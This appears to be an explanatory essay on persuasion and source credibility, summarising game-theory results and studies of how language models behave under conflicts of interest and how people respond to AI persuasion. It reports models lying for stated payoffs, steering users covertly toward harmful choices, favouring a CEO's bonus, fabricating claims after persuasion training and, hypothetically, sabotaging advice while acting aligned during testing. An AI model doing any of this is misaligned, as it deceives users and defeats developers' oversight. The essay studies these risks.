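Some of a distrusted source's influence is justified, because an argument that readers can check is evidence no matter who makes it. Forgetting cannot explain the influence that the Carters measured, since people had just learned who financed RT. Either the arguments persuaded people on their merits, or people discounted RT's claims too little, or both.

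In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students hear a proposal to introduce a compulsory final examination. The source was either a high school class or a national commission on higher education, and the arguments were either strong or weak. Students who thought the examination might affect them responded mainly to the strength of the arguments. Those who thought it would start ten years later responded mainly to the source. So people who care about a decision can judge an argument by its strength, whether its source is good or poor.

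A listener who checks every argument still has to allow for the ones the speaker left out. Suppose there are five good arguments for a policy and five against, and a broadcaster presents three of those in favor. A listener who takes them for a fair sample will think the case for the policy is strong. But if she knows the broadcaster would present only favorable arguments, she learns just that at least three good ones exist, which she may have expected anyway.

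The later gain from forgetting has no such justification, because the listener receives no new evidence. Yet she may be reasoning correctly from what she still remembers. Suppose that she starts at 50% on some claim, and that a quarter of what she reads comes from outlets that would make the claim whether or not it was true. The other outlets make it nine times in ten when it is true and one time in ten when it is false. If she knows that she read it in an outlet of the first kind, she should stay at 50%. If she remembers the claim but not where she read it, her belief should be

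(0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 74%.

The speaker benefits from the credibility of the other outlets. Reminding her of the source should bring her back to 50%. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some people of a distrusted speaker just before asking for their opinions a second time. In Kumkale and Albarracín's figures, agreement with the speaker fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those reminded and rose by 0.11 among the others. Both changes are in the expected direction, though either could be due to chance.

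## How do language models act when their interests conflict with the listener's?

The speakers and listeners so far have been people or the theory's perfectly rational players, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now play either role. Researchers can write a bias into a model's instructions (its prompt), run the same conversation thousands of times and record every message.

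Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models on Crawford and Sobel's game, in the version that the roofer plays. Each prompt gave the model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one message without explanation. The bias took five values from 0 to 0.12. Some prompts told the model to maximize its own payoff, some stressed honesty and some did neither. The models sent 39,569 messages in all. The listener was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to each model's own messages to estimate the state.

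### The truth plus the bias

In equilibrium, a speaker reveals only an interval containing the state. The models instead stated a number, usually the state plus the bias. With a bias of b = 0.12, the usual message for a state of 0.40 was 0.52, and a listener who knew this pattern could subtract the bias to recover the state.

The table shows how much the messages revealed, on a scale where 0 is babbling and 1 is full revelation. It leaves out Llama 3.3, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies.

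| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at a bias of b = 0.12 they still revealed about 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. Telling them to maximize their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

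The number 0.52 is false, so this isn't honesty. Cai and Wang's level-1 speakers told the same kind of lie because they expected to be believed. But like the roofer's naive customers, a listener who believed all of these messages would do better than a rational listener does in equilibrium.

The results also don't show that the models gave up a gain. Because the researchers fitted the listener to each model's messages, the listener learned to undo any consistent exaggeration. With this listener, the speaker does better by revealing the state than by using the equilibrium's intervals, as the roofer would under a contract to tell the exact truth. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

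### Whether the models can find the equilibrium

Another set of prompts gave the models the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. Four of the eight models were reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. These often stated a correct interval. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20 to 64%. The other four models almost never did.

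A model might also produce as many intervals as the prompt names without working out whether the bias allows that many. To check this, the researchers named two more intervals than the bias allows, such as four at b = 0.12, where only two are possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages. The other models each did so at most 2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 often answered with only a label, such as "Interval 9". But Gemini may have recalled the formula from its training text, since this version of the game is a textbook case.

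When asked which action was best for each side, the reasoning models answered correctly in 41 of 45 tests. But they never used the equilibrium unless the prompt mentioned it, and mentioning it raised the speaker's loss in 29 of 32 comparisons.

### A decoding error

The original analysis missed this ability. The listener program took the first number in each message and converted it to a state with a single linear formula, which works if every message is a bare number. But when the prompts mentioned intervals, some messages gave a range, such as 0.51 to 0.74, and others gave only a label, such as "Interval 7". The program treated 0.51 and 7 as points on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the equilibrium's seven intervals to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the analysis credited it with two intervals and an information score of 0.17.

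The researchers then decoded each format separately, which raised the estimate to six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. A low score in such a test can therefore mean that the listener misread the speaker rather than that the speaker revealed little. The researchers also added a check that compares the written interval with the correct ones without any statistical estimate, and the percentages of correct intervals above come from that check.

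### When the listener can check some claims

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, created a game called MixTalk, in which the listener can check only some of the speaker's claims. The speaker knows 12 or 24 facts about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim, half of them checkable, and pays a small cost for each fact it mentions. For some facts the speaker earns more if the listener's estimate is accurate, and for others if the estimate is too high. The listener pays for a limited number of checks and then estimates every fact. If a check exposes a false claim, the speaker pays a penalty.

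To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game under two other sets of rules with one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as the speaker and GPT-5 mini as the listener.

| Rules | Speaker's messages | Listener's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No checks, and claims cost nothing | Many more false claims | Least accurate and most suspicious |
| Some facts checkable at a price | Some false claims and some omissions | In between |
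| The listener sees the truth about any fact the speaker mentions | Few false claims, but selective omission | Most accurate |

Under the last set of rules, unravelling would lead the speaker to mention nearly every fact, although mentioning a fact apparently still had a cost, which could justify leaving some out. With no checks, Grok's messages were as free and uncheckable as those in the Crawford–Sobel game, where the models stayed informative. One model's openness in a cheap-talk game is therefore a poor guide to how another model will act in a different one.

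In the full tournament, every speaker met every listener. The table shows average scores, which could range from −1 to 1.

| Model | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a speaker and as a listener are "largely inverse". Kimi was among the best speakers but a weak listener, and Gemini was the reverse. But GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, the speakers' scores are close together, and five models are too few to establish a general rule.

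The models also scored points in different ways. Kimi made many false claims, which worked well with 12 facts, but listeners caught it more often with 24. Gemini said little, and listeners grew suspicious. GPT-4.1 mini almost never made a false claim as a speaker and still scored about as well as Gemini. As a listener, it estimated the facts about as accurately as the others but lost so many points on checks that its score was negative.

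### How well models discount a biased source

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested models only as listeners. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a number and then saw another player's figure. They moved their estimates further toward that figure when they had "spied" it than when the other player had offered it as advice, and further when the two players shared a reward than when they competed for one.

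In another experiment, models judged recommendations for a financial product, a property or a medical treatment. The recommender could be anyone from a stranger to a lover and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000. Models without extended reasoning discounted the recommendations much as people do (correlation above 0.9) and roughly as a rational listener would (correlation above 0.78). Reasoning models matched the rational listener less well, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.72.

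The language models mostly lost this ability on 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, where their correlation with the rational model fell below 0.2. This was partly because the transcripts contained a lot of other information, which distracted the models from who was speaking and why. Reminding them to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives brought them substantially closer to the rational model. The language models tested are old by now, so newer ones may do better.

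### Serving whoever the model reports to

In the games, the prompt states the model's payoff. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether a bias can appear without a stated payoff. They asked eight models to advise a fictional company on three spending decisions, in 5,757 trials. A document in the prompt showed that the CEO would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast was $30,000 short, so cutting research or marketing would secure the bonus. Two randomly varied sentences told the model whether it reported to the CEO, the board or an outside auditor. Every prompt also told the model to be objective.

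A forecast shortfall might be a legitimate reason to cut spending, so models reporting to the auditor or the board serve as a comparison. Models reporting to the CEO recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the forecast fell short than when it did not. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor. The difference between the CEO and auditor results is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but the difference between the CEO results and the other two combined is less likely to be due to chance. The forecast had no effect on a third decision, about equipment, which would not have changed operating income. In a follow-up with four models, all reporting to the CEO, the extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus was the CEO's and 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive.

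Five of the eight models showed a clear effect under the CEO, and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed none. So and Imas chose the models after pilot tests, partly to include some that would respond and some that would not, so this result is weak evidence of how common the effect is among models in general.

In a later experiment, So and Imas told the models how much future value the cut would destroy. The gap between models reporting to the CEO and to the auditor grew to 7.8 points, but almost all of it came from the auditor's models, which cut less when the bonus was at stake. So and Imas also excluded one model because its results were strongly in the opposite direction, and including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points.

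The prompts in the main experiment never told the model to help the CEO, and even the models reporting to the auditor mentioned the CEO's bonus in 41% of their explanations when it was at stake. Some explanations treated securing the bonus as an ordinary business reason, while others left it out. In one trial, the model calculated in its intermediate steps that the cut would secure the bonus and stated that the bonus should not drive the decision, but its explanation to the CEO cited only business risks. So and Imas caution that this doesn't show deliberate concealment, because the explanation is much shorter than the steps.

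Asking the model to identify any conflict of interest before advising reduced the effect of the shortfall by about a quarter in four models, though this reduction could be due to chance. Telling the model that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence its advice reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. This instruction changed the advice itself, whereas clients who learn of an adviser's conflict must work out for themselves how much to discount the advice.

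### A bias in the prompt and a bias from training

Experiments that put a bias in a model's prompt test how it responds to a description of an incentive, not how it pursues an aim of its own. The model gains nothing if the listener acts as its stated payoff favors. For similar reasons, *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception by its effect on the listener and doesn't assume that the model has intentions.

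Prompted biases can be strong but easy to remove, whereas a car seller still has a commission to earn when the buyer asks for a comparison. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave chatbots a company's interest in selling sponsored products. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a repeat of these experiments on twelve models. A user request of about one sentence removed the sponsored recommendations in every model, except those for harmful products.

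Honest reporting in a game with open payoffs may not carry over to other situations. According to *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), leading models readily break public promises when doing so serves their stated interest. In the resource game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), models lied without being told to, and lied more when the prompt allowed it. In one *AgentDecept* (2026) test, the model earns a bonus for an outcome that a sponsor prefers, and the user isn't shown this. That is closer to a hidden aim, though the aim is still in the prompt.

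Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models to persuade as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another model as the juror. Training rewarded the prosecutors for raising the juror's belief in guilt, whether or not the defendant was guilty. With a juror who started at 10%, the two prosecutors raised that belief to about 59% and 47% on average before training, and to about 96% after it. If 10% was the right starting point, a rational juror's belief would still have averaged 10% across all the cases, so this juror was far too trusting.

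Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Sound arguments were associated with larger changes in belief too, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrications. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable tactics, examples of honest persuasion and a penalty for misconduct.

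Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutors whether their fabricated claims were true. Training had made the models worse at recognizing fabrications, and they did worse when asked during a trial than when asked separately. Some fabrications were therefore errors that the model did not detect, so asking it whether its claims were true would not have exposed them.

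## Do people resist an AI once they are told what it wants?

The juror who believed the trained prosecutors was itself a language model. People also move toward the position of a chatbot that tries to persuade them, though less than that juror did. The largest test is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Each of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in one of three experiments. They rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and rated it again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. They measured its effect as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

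The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points on average. An earlier version moved them by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 in conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Instructing them to rely on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructing them to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the listener added a total of only about 0.4 points.

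*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it. The study asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued either for it or against it. In the first of three experiments, which used a version without the usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had almost the same effect. People who heard the case for the theory gained more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it, and they rated the model as no more biased.

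In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI adviser for imaginary decisions about money or personal troubles. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Neutral advisers worked for the user, while manipulative ones had instructions to steer the user covertly toward a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with a manipulative adviser and in about 30% with a neutral one (the paper gives both 28% and 36%). In the personal scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative adviser a list of psychological tactics made it no more effective.

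Most people found the manipulative advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked when the adviser had no special tactics, and 29% did when it had them. So the listeners in all these studies mostly believed the AI was on their side.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

The most common legal remedy is a label. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

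Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on written messages. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could change people's minds and a label would have the best chance of making a difference. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was not told who wrote it.

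The messages moved people by 9.7 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label, and the label is unlikely to have had an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 points less than those who thought a human had written the message, though that difference could be due to chance. Of the people who saw the AI label, 95% believed it.

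The theory gives no reason to expect anything else, because a listener can't infer from the word "AI" what the speaker wants her to do. She would have as much reason to discount the same one-sided message if a human policy expert had written it.

### Telling people what the AI was told to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a statement of the chatbot's aim. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each rated one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot used Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-based instructions, which also told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. It had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it could not adapt its approach to the notice.

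One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card, and then a banner throughout the chat, stating that their partner was an AI. A third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it was not supposed to admit this. The card included the instructions.

| What people saw | Average move toward the chatbot's position | Voiced disagreement in the chat |
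|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| Notice that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| The same notice plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The AI label made no difference, apparently because people already knew. In the group without a notice, 98% knew they had been talking to an AI, and 30% even remembered a label they had never seen. The statement of intent halved the shift, and the estimated reduction held for all 60 policies.

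People who saw the statement of intent looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They didn't cut the conversation short, and wrote slightly more messages than the others. About 79% of them remembered the statement. If the statement affected only those who remembered it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points, compared with an average of 6.7 for everyone who saw it. That 8.6-point reduction is close to two-thirds of the shift in the group that saw only the AI label.

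Everyone in the experiment, including the group without a notice, had read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They could therefore tell which side the chatbot was on, and it still moved them by 12.6 points. Knowing a speaker's side seems to protect people less than reading in plain words that it has orders to change their minds and to hide that aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the card had the effect, because everyone in the third group saw all of it. The order to hide the aim may have mattered most, since it suggests dishonesty as well as bias.

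### A general warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested an intervention that requires no knowledge of a particular chatbot's aims. Before the conversation, some participants read a one-paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

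In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's starting view, or took a random side if that view was near the middle. In the second experiment, a third group read the general warning and then a sentence stating which answer the model was instructed to promote.

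Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). They did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

The 48% figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests. Opinions shifted by an average of 8.4 points in the groups without a warning, and warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points, which implies a reduction of only about a quarter. The two averages weight the results differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain because the shifts varied so much between topics and studies.

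The warnings may also have worked better than the figures show. Someone who rates a policy at 85 once will often rate it a bit lower the next time, whatever happens in between. Because the models nearly always argued against the starting view, this drift counts as persuasion in the results, and no warning can prevent it. Orchinik and Rand note that the change in opinion is therefore not a clean measure of persuasion, although the comparison between people with and without a warning is fair.

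Stating the direction had no detectable added effect. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, and the warning that named the direction reduced it by 3.5. Each estimate could be off by more than 3 points, so the experiment would have missed a modest advantage. But one would expect only a small advantage, since anybody can see which side a chatbot is arguing for after a reply or two. People seem not to consider that it might have picked its facts to suit that side.

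Neither warning specifies how much people should discount the advice. Human advisers with a conflict of interest often inflated their advice to offset a disclosure, but a chatbot can't do this if it doesn't know about the warning.

### The bookshop

A study of shopping found much less protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500 real titles. A randomly chosen fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

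The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book. The last column gives a detection score, which is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
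| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people chose at random, 20% of choices would be sponsored. The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Judging from the published standard errors, the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. The instructions to promote had raised the share by 34 points over neutral descriptions, so halving their influence would have taken a reduction of about 17 points. Even if the true reduction was 12 points, the warning and labels did less here than the statement of intent did for political opinions.

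The comparison is flawed because the two groups signed up at different times. Salvi and colleagues tested the chatbot without a warning in January 2026 and the one with a warning in February. That could hide or create a difference of a few points, but probably not one of 17.

Telling the chatbot to hide its purpose reduced its effect by 20.5 points, far more than disclosing that purpose did, because the chatbot then tailored its praise to the reader less often and treated the other books more evenly. It still did much better than neutral placement, and fewer than one person in six reported any bias.

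### Why the warnings worked in one place and not the other

Most people don't care much which of several promising novels they read next. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably as good on average as the others, and a shopper lost little by taking the chatbot's suggestion. People who had chosen under its influence were about as likely as other shoppers to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. In the theory's terms, the conflict of interest was small, and even a rational shopper who understood it might have gone along. People have more reason to resist persuasion about politics, although the political experiments used issues on which opinions had proved movable.

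The notices also differed in what they disclosed. A "Sponsored" label marks the promoted book but doesn't show how the chatbot describes the others. In these conversations, the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats about the alternatives and describing them briefly and flatly. A shopper who discounted the praise for the sponsored book would still have seen four competitors that sounded dull. In some conversations the chatbot also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which may have had the same effect as the blogger's disclosure that readers took as a sign of expertise.

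The reaction to the debriefing supports this reading. After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues explained what the chatbot had been doing and let people reconsider whether to keep the book. The share who kept it fell by 5 percentage points among those who had seen the warning and labels, about as much as among those who hadn't. If the labels had already made the chatbot's purpose clear, the explanation should have changed fewer minds in that group.

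The two kinds of experiment also measured different outcomes. An opinion scale records partial changes of mind that a choice of one book can miss. If a shopper's preference for the sponsored book falls from strong to slight, she still picks it. The same skepticism toward the AI could therefore have a large effect on ratings and a small one on choices.

People's ratings of an adviser are a poor guide to its influence on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to split a possible prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they gave the charity an average of £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 after no advice, differences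 that could be due to chance. The AI had no instructions to persuade anyone and tended to suggest about the same amount as the human advisers, so this doesn't show that AI can't change how people spend money. It does suggest not reading too much into the colder ratings of the chatbot with a declared aim.

### Telling people afterwards

At the end, Costello and colleagues also told people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the model had misled them. These people then had a second conversation, in which the model rebutted its own false claims. Their belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to below where it had started.

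This is a much better result than in the bookshop, where most people who had kept their book still kept it after the debriefing. But people in Costello's experiments received a rebuttal along with the disclosure, so the rebuttal may account for most of the effect. Evidence can also refute a conspiracy theory, whereas a reader who has come to like the sound of a novel has no particular error to correct.

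### The half that remains

A rational listener who knew the chatbot's aim should have moved less than 6.3 points on average. She would already expect a decent case for the policy. If her expectations were accurate, cases that were weaker than she expected would offset those that were stronger, just as the roofer with a known bias couldn't change average spending.

Some of the 6.3 points may not be persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group that rated the same policy twice without a persuasive conversation, so they can't rule out that ratings would have risen anyway. Such a rise is unlikely to explain most of the movement in the groups that saw no statement of intent, because the same 60 positions produced shifts of 10 to 21 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which did have a control group. It could explain a larger share of the half that remained in the groups that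 saw one.

Another possibility is that people learned something. They may have misjudged how strong the arguments would be, because few people know the best case for an unfamiliar policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked policies on which chatbots had been unusually persuasive before, and there may well be good arguments for these that most people haven't heard. An automated fact-check also rated 96% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as more accurate than not. Someone who learns seven true and surprising facts has reason to change her mind, even if she knows why the speaker chose them.

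But the people in the experiment could not easily tell that the facts were true, which the researchers learned by checking each claim with a model that searches the web. In a chat of a few minutes, a real statistic looks much like an invented one, and a claim that a listener could check but doesn't is close to cheap talk for her. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the fact-based instructions, compared with 78% under the others. The extra errors evidently did not reduce persuasion enough to cancel the advantage of making more claims.

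Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to test whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive. Costello and colleagues have better evidence that truth can matter. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This effect came from restricting the model and didn't require listeners to become better at judging its claims.

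Most likely, people discount the chatbot's claims too little and also learn something useful from them. An experiment could separate these two effects by telling everyone the chatbot's aim and varying whether it may invent facts, but none of these experiments did. If people were sorting good claims from bad ones, the chatbot that couldn't invent facts would keep more of its influence.

The missing test also matters for judging whether disclosure is good. When a chatbot's claims are mostly accurate, halving its effect protects people from one-sidedness but may also lead them to dismiss true claims. The statement of intent made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and support stronger penalties for it. Yet the chatbot's claims were almost as accurate as those the other groups heard (95% passed the fact-check, compared with 96%), so an honest campaign that disclosed its intent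 would face the same reaction.

### What remains untested

Each person in these experiments had one conversation and saw one notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the effect of a notice may weaken as people get used to it, as most have with cookie banners and small print. Repeated conversations could also make people more resistant by teaching them how a persuasive chatbot behaves. The two experiments on warnings measured opinions only right after the chat. If people forget the notice sooner than the arguments, as they forgot the editor's note in the sleeper-effect experiments, a chatbot could regain some of its lost influence within weeks.

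The stakes were also low. Nobody had to live with the policy they rated, and the book was worth a few dollars. People deciding about surgery or savings might take a warning more seriously, but they might also depend more on the adviser because they know less. The experiments on politics required at least two or three exchanges, so they can't show how many people would have closed the window after reading the notice. Outside the laboratory, a disclosure may protect people mainly by leading them to leave.

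Another gap is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot did not know about the card, so it could not respond to it. A chatbot that knew what people had read could admit its aim, concede a few points and offer sources, which sometimes helps distrusted human speakers gain credibility. It could also exaggerate more.

All these notices described an AI following instructions from someone such as a campaign or a shop, which is an ordinary conflict of interest. None stated that the AI had a hostile aim of its own. If one had, people might have discounted everything the AI said, as they should according to the theory, or found the notice far-fetched and ignored it. The researchers also knew their notices were true, because they had written the chatbot's instructions.

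## Would people know that a misaligned AI's aims differ from theirs?

Researchers could print their chatbot's instructions on a card, but nobody writes down the aims of a misaligned AI. Its developers have to infer those aims from its behavior, and the public depends on what developers, journalists and rival companies report.

### Four levels of knowledge

Suppose a town council takes planning advice from an AI system whose training left it with its own aim of getting as many data centers built as possible. Its influence over the council depends on who knows about this aim.

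If people don't know that a misaligned AI's aims differ from theirs, it has as much influence over them as a friend would. The members approve every data center it recommends, just as the buyer believed the car seller.

If only experts suspect that the AI's aims differ from the members', the members still believe what it tells them. The AI loses influence only when the experts act, for example by retraining it, withdrawing it or publishing a warning that the members read.

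If most council members believe that the AI has this aim, they will discount its praise for data centers. But a member who thinks her colleagues still trust the AI may keep quiet to avoid looking paranoid. The council can then approve a plan that most of its members privately doubt.

If the aim is common knowledge, the members of a group can openly set aside the AI's opinion on data centers, and each can count on the others to do the same. A single listener doesn't need common knowledge, since she can ignore advice without anyone's agreement, but a council, a company board or an army staff often does.

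Each level concerns a particular aim. If the members learn only that the system is misaligned in some way, they can't tell whether to distrust its views on data centers or on parking. They can only discount everything it tells them by the same amount, which gives its good advice too little weight and its bad advice too much.

### Is a known saboteur worth following?

Even a listener who knows that her adviser works against her may have good reason to keep listening. Suppose she would answer 70% of questions correctly on her own. Her adviser deliberately gives her the wrong answer to 2% of questions and answers 95% of the rest correctly. She knows this but can't tell which questions the adviser sabotages.

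On the 98 ordinary questions, following the adviser gives her 98 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 24.5 more right answers than she would get alone. On the 2 sabotaged questions, she gets none right, when she would have got 1.4 right alone. If a sabotaged question matters w times as much to her as an ordinary one, following pays as long as

24.5 > 1.4w, or w < 17.5.

The table shows how well she does when she counts each question by how much it matters.

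| Her policy | All questions matter equally | Sabotaged ones matter 17.5 times as much | Sabotaged ones matter 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the adviser on everything | 93% | 70% | 47% |
| Ignore the adviser | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ignore the adviser only on sabotaged questions | 94.5% | 88% | 82% |

If she can tell which questions the adviser sabotages, she should follow it on the others, however much the sabotaged ones matter. She doesn't need to identify them exactly. If she knows only that both are among ten questions on one topic and decides those ten herself, she scores 81% in the last column, almost as much as with perfect knowledge. She loses the adviser's help on only eight ordinary questions, so this is worth doing whenever a sabotaged question matters more than about 1.4 times as much as an ordinary one.

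If a council knows that its AI adviser wants data centers built, it can decide about data centers itself and still take the AI's advice on drains. But the AI might also promote its aim through answers about power lines or water supply, so the members would have to consider which other topics affect data centers.

A listener who only suspects sabotage has even less reason to stop. If she puts the chance that her adviser is a saboteur at 10%, and thinks it is otherwise right about 95% of all questions, the threshold becomes

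(0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 24.5) / (0.1 × 1.4) ≈ 178.

The threshold also rises as the gap in ability grows. A listener who would be right only half the time on her own should follow a known saboteur's advice unless the sabotaged questions matter more than 44 times as much as the others. People will therefore have more reason to follow the advice of misaligned AI systems as those systems become more capable.

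This result is less reassuring for society as a whole than for a single listener. An AI that can choose which answers to sabotage will choose those that matter most to its aim, and these may matter little to any one user. Suppose a thousand councils each benefit from the AI's advice, but each approves one more data center than it should. Each council may be right to keep using the AI, even though the AI gains a thousand extra data centers in total.

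### Why the aim could stay hidden

Developers test their systems and retrain or withhold those that show unwanted aims. A misaligned system that can anticipate this will serve its aim best by behaving like an aligned one while anyone is checking, just as the enemy in Sobel's model gives correct tips while the bets are small.

Ordinary mistakes also make sabotage hard to detect. In the example, an honest adviser would be wrong 5% of the time and the saboteur 6.9%. Even if the listener later learned the right answer to every question, she would typically need about 880 answers before her records favored sabotage by 20 to 1. If the adviser sabotages only questions whose answers she never learns, her records will never show it.

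An older essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, describes how such trust could arise. A user finds that her assistant is reliably right about everyday matters she can check, so she comes to rely on it for those she can't, and eventually lets it choose which news she reads. More optimistically, the essay also says that people whose ancestors had to avoid manipulation shouldn't be easy to sway in short conversations with someone they distrust. A misaligned AI would therefore need to win their trust first. The essay puts a 30% chance on an assistant this trusted becoming technically possible at least a year before AI systems can plan over long periods, but calls its probabilities "very made-up".

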